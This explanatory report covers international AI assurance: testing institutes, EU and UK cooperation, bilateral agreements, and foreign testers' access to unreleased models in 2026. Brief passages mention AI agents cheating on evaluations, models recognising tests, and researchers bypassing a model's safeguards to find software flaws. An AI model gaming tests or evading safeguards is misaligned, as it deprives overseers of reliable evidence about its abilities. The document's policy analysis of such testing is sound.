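# Joint international AI assurance: shared testing, mutual recognition and EU-UK cooperation

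## What AI assurance is and which public bodies do it

AI assurance means producing and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated requirements, through testing, audit, certification or other means. Developers do it for their own products, and specialist firms do it for paying customers. Since 2023 governments have done it too, through public institutes that test the most capable models. Joint international assurance is the attempt to share this work across borders. It ranges from two institutes exchanging information about a test to, most ambitiously, one country accepting another's findings in place of its own. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network for this purpose. In November 2026 the leaders of the EU and the UK announced plans for a digital partnership that could cover AI safety.

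### The terms, applied to one system

All the terms can be explained with one invented example. A company in California trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it worldwide. A software firm in Leeds uses the model to build a product that reads patients' messages to their doctor and sorts them by urgency. Clinics in Britain, France, Canada and Japan buy the product. The model is the trained network, and the system is the whole product, including the model, the firm's instructions, the link to patient records and any safeguards.

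The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems. techUK (2024), a trade association of British technology companies, explains these three steps. For the message sorter, measuring means gathering data on its performance, such as how often it marks an emergency as routine. Evaluating means assessing the risk from that error rate against a benchmark or standard. Communicating means giving the clinics the result in a form they can use.

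People who test advanced models use the word *evaluation* more narrowly, for a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. An evaluator might give the Californian model a hundred tasks in breaking into computer networks and count how many it completes, or try to persuade it to help with requests it normally refuses. A clinic would need a separate test to find out whether the product recognises the symptoms of a stroke.

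An *audit* is an independent examination against set criteria. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists bias audits among the common methods. In a bias audit, the auditor assesses a system's inputs and outputs, and might find that the sorter ranks messages in broken English too low. Other audits look at the organisation, such as who approved the release and who monitors the product afterwards. Auditors need access, which can range from a folder of documents to full "white box" access to a model's inner workings. The UK government found that assurance firms often struggle to get the access they need, because their customers worry about commercial secrets or do not know what an auditor requires.

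*Certification* is a written finding that something conforms to a standard, so a buyer needs to check what was certified. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages its AI. If the firm in Leeds holds a certificate against it, the clinics learn that the firm has orderly procedures, but not whether the sorter works. A certificate for the product would be separate, and the UK government left product certification out of its roadmap.

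*Accreditation* is a formal finding that a laboratory or certifier is itself competent and impartial. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, makes that finding, and it is now developing accreditation for the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS therefore assesses the certifier, which in turn assesses the firm in Leeds.

Most of this chain of accreditation and certification is still missing for AI. Britain had over 524 companies in the assurance market in 2024, but the UK government found the quality of their services unclear. None of the organisations that issued certificates of competence in AI assurance had UKAS accreditation. The government considered certifying the processes that assurance firms use but postponed it, partly because a certificate can suggest that experts agree on methods when they do not. A foreign authority also has little reason to trust a certificate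 when nobody has checked the certifier. International cooperation has so far focused on testing models, which public institutes can do themselves.

### What each public body may do

The UK government founded the first of these institutes, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, so it would take an interest in the Californian model's skill at network intrusion but very little in the message sorter. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through evaluations before release, but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and that only legislation could change that. If the Californian company declines, AISI cannot fine it or keep the model off the British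 market. AISI's remit may be widening a little, since techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes a role for it, with the National Physical Laboratory, in the measurement work of a new British assurance consortium.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act of 2024 once they are on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Supervising the message sorter would fall mainly to authorities in the member states.

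The Californian company therefore has different relationships with AISI and the AI Office. It can show AISI an unfinished model, hear about the flaws and fix them without facing a legal penalty. It can also stop inviting AISI, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. The AI Office does not need an invitation, but a company's lawyers have good reason to give a regulator only what the law requires. If both bodies take part in a joint test, the participants have to settle early on whether the AI Office may receive evidence that a developer volunteered to AISI.

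In 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing. By November 2026, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which some experts call more aspirational than accurate. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* connects the change to a September executive order.

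The centre's tasks have changed much less than its name. NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*; Anthropic and OpenAI had done so earlier. The centre is also to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task that has no counterpart at AISI.

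The centre is no longer the only American tester, and may not be the main one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, provides for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. NIST has a smaller role. The agencies in charge must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days prove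 too short. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, so the government can evidently compel a developer by other routes, even though the centre cannot.

Much of the American scheme is not public. The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments, which is the most awkward gap for foreign partners. In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited press reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings, and asked that publication continue where possible. Some publication has continued. NIST lists an assessment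 of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after those reports, and in November the centre put draft guidance out for comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similar centre by statute.

Canada, Japan, Singapore and France have institutes closer to the British type, and none of the four is a regulator. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public technology agency. In the same year, Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada placed its institute in the federal industry department. France formed its institute, INESIA, in early 2025 as a federation of existing state laboratories and agencies under the secretariat for defence and national security. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions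 in AI measurement* (2026) describes recent Singaporean work on how to test whole systems, Canadian work on what evaluators should disclose, and French work on what to test first when money is short.

### From Bletchley to the Network

These bodies all grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain set up its institute that month and other governments followed, often with British help. Leaders agreed to link the institutes at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France (also represented through the EU), Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

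In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents this as a change of focus towards the science of measurement. The UK and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes earlier that year.

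It is doubtful that much else changed. AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul, where the members completed their first guidance for evaluators, lists the same ten members. The Network had no power over developers before December 2025 and gained none. Measurement was not a new interest either, since the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says that members had exchanged knowledge on evaluation from the beginning. But the new name no longer states a purpose. "Safety" gave a reason for testing, whereas measurement can equally serve a safety case, trade policy or marketing, and in the December announcement the department called public trust vital to the adoption of AI. The United States was still a member in July 2026, and a more technical name may have made that easier, though no government has given this as the reason.

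### The case for working together, and the case against

The Californian model is the same in all four countries, so if each national institute tests the model's skill at network intrusion, four teams do nearly the same job and the developer answers the same questions four times. The people who can do this work are scarce. British assurance firms told the UK government that they struggle to find staff who combine machine learning with law, governance and standards, and AISI recruits from the same pool but pays less than private companies. A small country may not be able to staff a full set of tests.

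Governments also have unequal access to unreleased models. The American centre has agreements with the leading developers, AISI relies on their goodwill, and most governments have neither. Even AISI's access is fragile. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. A government without access can learn about an unreleased model only from the developer or from another government that has tested it.

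Separate tests of the same model can also produce conflicting results. British testers might report that the model completed 60 of 100 intrusion tasks, while Japanese testers report 35. The model may behave differently in Japanese, which would be a real finding. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the Network's members agree safeguards may work differently across languages. Or one team could simply have given the model better tools and more attempts. A minister reading the two reports cannot tell which explanation is right, and the developer will quote the lower figure. An agreed method would at least rule out differences in tools and attempts.

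The disadvantage is a loss of independence. A Canadian official who relies on an American finding is relying on a centre whose duties include resisting foreign regulation of American companies, and whose freedom to publish is in some doubt. The finding may be sound, but the official has no means of checking it and will have to defend it to the Canadian public.

Shared testing methods also spread mistakes. Several national institutes, including the American one, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. This saves effort, but a fault in the software, or in a popular test that runs on it, could produce the same wrong result in several countries, and their agreement would look like confirmation. AI agents can also cheat on evaluations, a problem that NIST features on the centre's research blog, and an agent that finds a shortcut through a shared test will find it wherever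 that test is used.

The third objection is delay. A single institute can change its tests in the week a new model arrives, but the Network took 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance document, and it left further work on agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for later. According to AISI, the members and guests at the San Diego meeting could not even agree on how flexible a report template should be.

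These objections are strongest against accepting another country's results and much weaker against sharing tools and staff, which leaves each government free to reach its own conclusion. Some duplication is worthwhile in any case. A second laboratory that tests the Californian model by a different method may catch an error the first one missed, but only if it still has its own experts and its own access to the model. The savings are clearest in routine work, such as building test environments and checking logs, and least convincing for findings on which a government might act, for example by keeping a model off its market.

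## What governments promise each other in testing agreements

Governments have set out much of their cooperation on testing in short bilateral texts, which ministers often sign during a visit or alongside a conference. Between April 2024 and November 2026, Britain concluded at least seven, with the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and Norway. They mainly cover the less contentious kinds of sharing, such as methods and staff. In two of them, the passage on the institutes is a single bullet point.

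### The British agreements

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed the first of these agreements on 1 April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit. It was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the signatories intend to do and is not meant to be a treaty. The two countries' AI safety institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do safety research together and run at least one joint test, according to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). The partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

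In September 2025 both countries, by then under new governments, signed a second memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal. Most of it concerns nuclear energy, quantum computing and building data centres. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* puts the institutes last in its list of joint work on AI, with a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". Unlike the first memorandum, it does not mention a joint test, and the word "safety" does not appear in the part on AI. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, though the text shows the change of focus more clearly than the strengthening.

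Canada and Britain began their partnership in May 2024 with a joint statement by ministers, before Canada had opened its institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) records that they renewed it on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London. The other three agreements date from 2026. Australia signed a memorandum in May, Germany issued a joint statement with Britain while Liz Kendall was still technology secretary, and Norway signed a statement of intent on 12 November.

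Norway does not belong to the Network, and Germany takes part only through the EU, so a bilateral agreement is their most direct link to AISI. Agreements with Canada, Australia and the United States, which already meet AISI in the Network, have to add something the Network does not provide.

### Information, staff, tests and standards

All seven texts cover information exchange, but they differ in the kind of information. Under the 2024 memorandum, the British and American institutes share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The exception for contracts is large, because a developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model can require confidentiality in its contract. The memorandum then does not entitle the American centre to the results.

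The German and Norwegian texts concentrate on best practice in how to run a test, and not necessarily on what a particular test found. Norway's also covers knowledge of what advanced systems can do and the risks they pose, and it involves the two countries' cyber security agencies. In the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's copy of the *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, noted that the cooperation reflects the powers EU law gives to the AI Office. Those powers limit what Germany can share. If the AI Office compels the Californian developer to hand over documents about its model, an agreement between London and Berlin does not give AISI access to them, because Germany does not hold them.

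Only the renewed Canadian partnership provides a route for sensitive findings. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions "appropriate Five Eyes channels", which belong to the intelligence partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Two institutes can discuss test design by email, but a finding that a model can help someone attack a power grid needs a secure system and readers with security clearance. The route is limited, because neither Germany nor Norway belongs to the Five Eyes.

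Britain and Canada started with the firmest wording on staff exchanges. In May 2024 they agreed to "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK on advancing artificial intelligence*. Two and a half years later they promised only to explore staff exchanges. The Australian memorandum will "open the door" to them, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Secondments deserve a firmer commitment, because much of an evaluator's skill lies in telling whether a failure comes from the model or from the test setup, and people learn that more easily by working on a test than by reading someone else's protocol.

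Joint tests are the rarest promise in these agreements, and only the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States definitely commits to one. The two governments made that promise easy to keep by choosing "a publicly accessible model", which they could test without early access from a developer. Britain and Canada now intend to explore "coordinated evaluation activities", which could mean a joint test or just an agreement that Canada will test for one risk and Britain for another.

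The Canadian renewal goes furthest on standards. The two governments plan interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This recognition applies to practices, so Canada has not promised to accept British test results. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reported joint work on international standards, but the UK-German statement does not promise any.

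| Agreement | Information | Staff | Joint tests | Standards | Resources, duration and legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US, April 2024 | All activities, within law and contracts | Explore exchanges | At least one, on a public model | Work with other governments on testing standards | Not covered in the official summary |
| UK-US, September 2025 | Better understanding of the most advanced models | Exchange talent | None | Best practice in measurement and standards | No money; 180 days' notice; not binding |
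| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Expertise in testing | Set up exchanges and secondments | None | Regular exchange of information | Shared computing; no end date; memorandum to follow |
| UK-Australia, May 2026 | Capabilities and research findings | Possible exchanges | None announced | International best practice in testing | Not covered in the announcement |
| UK-Germany, 2026 | Best practice in evaluation | Exchange of knowledge and expertise | None | None | No money or end date |
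| UK-Canada, October 2026 | Capabilities, risks and methods; secure channels | Explore exchanges | Explore coordinated evaluations | Interoperable standards for AI security | No money or end date |
| UK-Norway, November 2026 | Best practice; capabilities and risks | None | None | Dialogue and cooperation on international standards | Available resources only; no rights or obligations |

### Money, duration and legal force

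None of the published texts contains a budget for testing. The closest is a clause in the 2024 statement with Canada, under which AISI was to share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for AI research, for joint work with the Canadian institute. The 2026 renewal does not mention computing. Norway and Britain made their cooperation subject to "available resources", and the 2025 memorandum commits neither side to spend anything. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), called that memorandum "relatively light on detail" and noted that neither government had to change a law or policy.

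Clauses on duration are almost as scarce. The Canadian, German and Norwegian texts have no end date and no procedure for leaving. Under the 2025 memorandum, either side may give notice to leave, and if they cannot agree on a date, cooperation ends after 180 days. The memorandum also provides for a working group of ministers within six months and a review every year. But both periods run from the date it "becomes operative", which depends on substantive progress with a separate trade deal, so no review is due if the trade talks stall.

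The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the plainest about its legal force. It expresses intentions and "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". If AISI stopped cooperating, Norway could complain to a minister but not to a court. The 2025 memorandum contains a similar disclaimer. Even without one, such texts can usually be recognised by their vocabulary. They have "participants" where a treaty has parties, and the participants "intend" to do things that parties to a treaty "shall" do. The Norwegian text is even more tentative, committing ministers only to "explore collaboration" in "potential areas".

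### What the signatories have delivered

The 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States has the best record. The two institutes had promised to test a public model, and before the end of that year they had gone further by jointly testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of release. It is less clear whether they exchanged staff. The governments planned to explore exchanges in 2024 and carry them out in 2025, but the second memorandum does not mention anyone who had moved in between.

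The British announcement of the renewal does not name a joint test, secondment or paper from the Canadian partnership's first two and a half years, though it was an obvious place to list them. The one recent joint product it cites, a June 2026 call for organisations to act on the cyber risks of AI, came through the Five Eyes cyber partnership, not the institutes. The institutes may have done work they have not made public, as one would expect with security research. But the two governments first promised to set up secondments and now promise only to explore them, which suggests that few staff, if any, have been seconded.

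It is too early to judge the other three agreements, especially the Norwegian one. None of the three announcements reports any completed joint work. The signatories have also made the agreements hard to judge later, because the announcements don't name a first project, a date or a number of staff. "Sharing best practice" could mean a year of joint engineering or two video calls. Outsiders could tell which if the signatories named a test, as the 2024 memorandum did, and a deadline, which the memorandum lacked.

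### Agreements without Britain

In November 2024 the EU AI Office signed an administrative arrangement with Singapore's institute that covers joint testing, information exchange and standards. Such an arrangement is the Commission's equivalent of a memorandum, a working agreement between public bodies that does not bind the EU as a treaty would. The EU also has broader digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada, in which AI is one of several subjects.

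Germany has been the busiest member state. It announced a partnership with France on AI safety and development on 17 July 2026, with some projects already in preparation, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The two governments meant the partnership to complement the EU's framework. Germany has also issued a declaration with Canada, and the two countries launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance alongside it. The alliance is industrial policy and only loosely related to testing. The AI Governance Tracker, an online register of policy documents, describes it as a way to build national AI capacity and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

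Nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The United States, Germany, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. In the text, available as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and results. This promise is more specific than most in the bilateral agreements.

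If they do this, a Norwegian official could compare British and Japanese results for the same model without having to ask either government for them. But the declaration has no deadline, and nobody is responsible for running the repository or deciding which findings count as sensitive. The developers make a weaker commitment, to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could meet without changing its practices.

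### The reported group of "middle powers"

In 2026 some reports described a more ambitious British project. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Names France, Germany, Canada, and Japan as AI Coalition Partners* presented the four countries as members of a British-led initiative of "middle powers", states with AI expertise but less influence than the United States or China. It said the group would produce a plan for AI hardware in June and guidance on evaluating models in July. The report relied on a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird and acknowledged that no government source had confirmed the coalition.

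The likely origin is *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026), a speech Liz Kendall gave on 28 April at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. Kendall argued for closer work with "so-called middle power nations" and listed the partnerships Britain already had: science and technology with Germany, a technology pact with France, joint work on AI security with Canada and a digital partnership with Japan. These are four separate bilateral relationships, and the speech does not announce a coalition, but a reader could easily mistake the list for one.

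No British-led middle-power group has been confirmed, nor has any output from one. The hardware plan was a British industrial policy, which Kendall wanted to launch at London Tech Week. She promised the July guidance through the Network, which also includes the United States.

Canada has come closer to organising one. Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September 2026. Four days later he said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The G7 includes the United States, so that would be a different kind of club. The Paris Declaration includes Britain, France, Canada, Japan and five other governments, but not Germany.

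### Whether a non-binding text is enough

The usual argument for informal agreements is that they are quick, and there is good evidence for it. In the twelve weeks from late August 2026, Britain issued a *Joint Declaration of Intent* on AI with Ukraine (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), renewed its partnership with Canada, signed the Paris Declaration and reached its agreement with Norway. Treaties take longer. A British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and a formal American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Donelan signed the 2024 memorandum and told Parliament about it two weeks later in a written statement (the Lords version is UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)).

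Informal texts are also easy to keep in force when governments reorganise. The American institute has changed its name since April 2024 without anyone having to ratify an amendment. Britain's statement with Germany names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the responsible ministry, while its agreement with Norway, later the same year, names a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A treaty could also allow for such changes, but only if its drafters had anticipated them.

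One objection to agreements that ministers can sign quickly is that their successors can drop them just as quickly. The United States, for example, suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain in December 2025, less than three months after it was signed. British officials said Washington had pushed for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). The American complaints included British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Talks had resumed by February 2026, but by October the deal had been only partly revived, with Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still unresolved, as Kirkwood wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's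 AI Ambitions* (2026).

The dispute arose between the same two administrations that had signed the deal, because they had tied the institutes' work to a trade negotiation unrelated to AI testing. The exit clause did not help Britain because the United States suspended implementation instead of giving notice of withdrawal, and the memorandum has no rules for suspension. A sentence that leaves existing agreements between the two countries unaffected probably limited the damage, since it kept the 2024 memorandum in place on paper.

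The UK-Canada partnership, by contrast, has survived changes of leader in both countries. Since May 2024, Britain has gone from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham, and Canada from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney. The partnership never had legal force, but both new leaders' governments chose to renew it. Informal agreements therefore do not automatically lapse when governments change, but last as long as both sides want them. The shrinking promise on secondments suggests that a partnership can also fade without anyone ending it.

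A treaty with the same contents would not have done much better, because a binding duty to explore staff exchanges is still only a duty to explore them. In September 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, a request it has since reversed, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The request did not break any promise in the published texts, because neither memorandum guarantees AISI access to American models. Governments also leave treaties, although they usually have to give notice first.

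Non-binding agreements are therefore good enough for most of what governments have promised so far. Institutes that find it useful to compare methods will do so without a treaty, and a treaty would not make them do it well. Binding rules would be worthwhile for firmer promises: to protect a developer's confidential information once it crosses a border, to pay for a shared laboratory over several years, or to accept another country's test result in law. They would also be worthwhile for a guarantee of early access to models, but they would have to bind developers as well as the two governments. The Californian company is not a party to any agreement between London and Washington, so it could still refuse to show AISI its next model unless American law required it to cooperate.

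## How foreign testers get access to models and share findings

No agreement between governments obliges a developer to give anyone access to a model, so a foreign tester has to ask the developer. Usually the tester requests an unreleased model, the developer decides whether and when to provide it, and a contract sets the other terms. The tester works to the developer's release date and reports to the developer first, which leaves some time to fix faults. Outsiders may later read a summary, often in the system card, the document where the developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards.

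### One model and its testers

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has safeguards against certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only approved people and organisations can use it directly. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before the launch. AISI, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models, did not get access to it.

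METR (2026) published the terms of its access to an Anthropic model. It worked unpaid and assessed only the model's ability to do AI research. For ten business days, METR could send the model tasks through an API and read its written reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and ran a small number of tests itself. It then drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and approved the final text for the system card.

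METR disclosed all this, so readers can take it into account. But a government that used the summary would be relying largely on Anthropic's figures, in wording Anthropic had been able to change. A public institute would want stronger terms, above all the right to tell its own ministers what it found without the developer's permission.

Legal commentary on Mondaq advises American developers to check three things before they share an unreleased model with their government: which materials they will hand over, who will receive them and how the recipients will protect them. Developers face the same questions when the tester is foreign, and the choice of recipients matters most in joint work.

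### What each kind of access allows

Like any paying customer, AISI could test the Californian model's skill at network intrusion through the public interface without special permission, but it would often get refusals. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked on that occasion, but it says little about whether the model could have broken into the network. AISI needs to know that in case attackers one day bypass the safeguard.

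A version with fewer safeguards, or none, lets the tester measure the model's underlying ability. Mythos 5.1 is closer to this than Fable 5.1 is. Providing such a version is riskier for the developer, because anyone who steals the tester's login gets a model that will help with an attack. Testers also need the ordinary version to test the safeguards that the public will encounter.

Some questions can only be answered with access to the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A tester with the weights could retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or look for signs that it recognises a test. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers have good reason to keep them on their own computers. But *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian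 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. An institute that asked for a copy would have to protect it at least as well as the developer does, and if laboratories in several countries held copies, the model would be only as secure as the laboratory with the weakest protection.

Internal documents give testers different information, such as what the developer tested, what it left out and who decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. They are easy to share but hard to verify without access to the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated if they are to help developers find jailbreaks (ways of bypassing safeguards) and similar faults. Developers may well become less willing to grant that access, because the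 models will also be more valuable and more dangerous.

### American controls in June 2026

AISI has no power to compel access, so access in Britain depends on contracts and the developer's goodwill. The American scheme also looks voluntary on paper. Just Security, an online legal journal, argued that the June executive order could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory, because the order cited no statute allowing this and Congress had passed no new one.

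The voluntary framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, also pointed to a loophole for models that a developer has built but not disclosed, and proposed that the duty to disclose apply at every stage of development.

Export controls gave the administration a much stronger tool. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He ordered the company to suspend exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic said Lutnick's letter forced it to take both models down for all users, days after their launch.

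The government acted after researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to find software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to an Anthropic blog post described in AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic objected that rival models could do the same. The Irish Times's *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports, citing people close to the matter, that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier. If they were right, passing a voluntary test did not protect Anthropic from action by the department that ran it.

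The administration eased the ban in stages. It first let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 was widely available again, while Mythos 5 would go only to organisations in the United States that the government had approved. The week before, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

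Governments need a way to act quickly when they learn of a serious flaw in a model, and the administration could point to a specific one. But Lutnick's order did not distinguish foreign safety testers, such as AISI's British staff, from foreign attackers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the order cut allied governments off from a model important to their security.

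It may also have weakened the voluntary system at home. A legal expert argued in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that other developers have little reason to cooperate if Anthropic believes that government testing is inaccurate and can still lead to drastic action. But developers are at least as likely to become more cooperative. One that has seen a competitor lose its newest product for more than two weeks may agree to almost any White House request, and the events of September fit that reading better.

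### AISI loses access and regains it

Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations received the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including international ones.

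On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to these models either. The same day, Trump met Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, at the United Nations in New York.

Politico reported two days later that this was because the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Both companies declined to comment.

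A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for making foreign partners wait. The first was that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This supports a short delay for cyber tests, because a model that finds software flaws will find them in American networks too, and the people who defend those networks want a head start. It does much less to explain why AISI should wait to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The official's second reason was that "they're American companies", and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. That would justify making any foreign tester wait, regardless of the risk being tested or how secure the tester's laboratory is.

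The administration dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October that Butcher summarises. The report covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as from Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, described the change more cautiously, saying that American developers could now give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. They were not required to do so. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, and it is unclear from the press reports whether American agencies still go first.

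Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. In practice the gap was longer, because AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report. The reversal also came too late for AISI to test Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models before they went on sale. AISI could still examine them, but customers would already be exposed to any faults it found.

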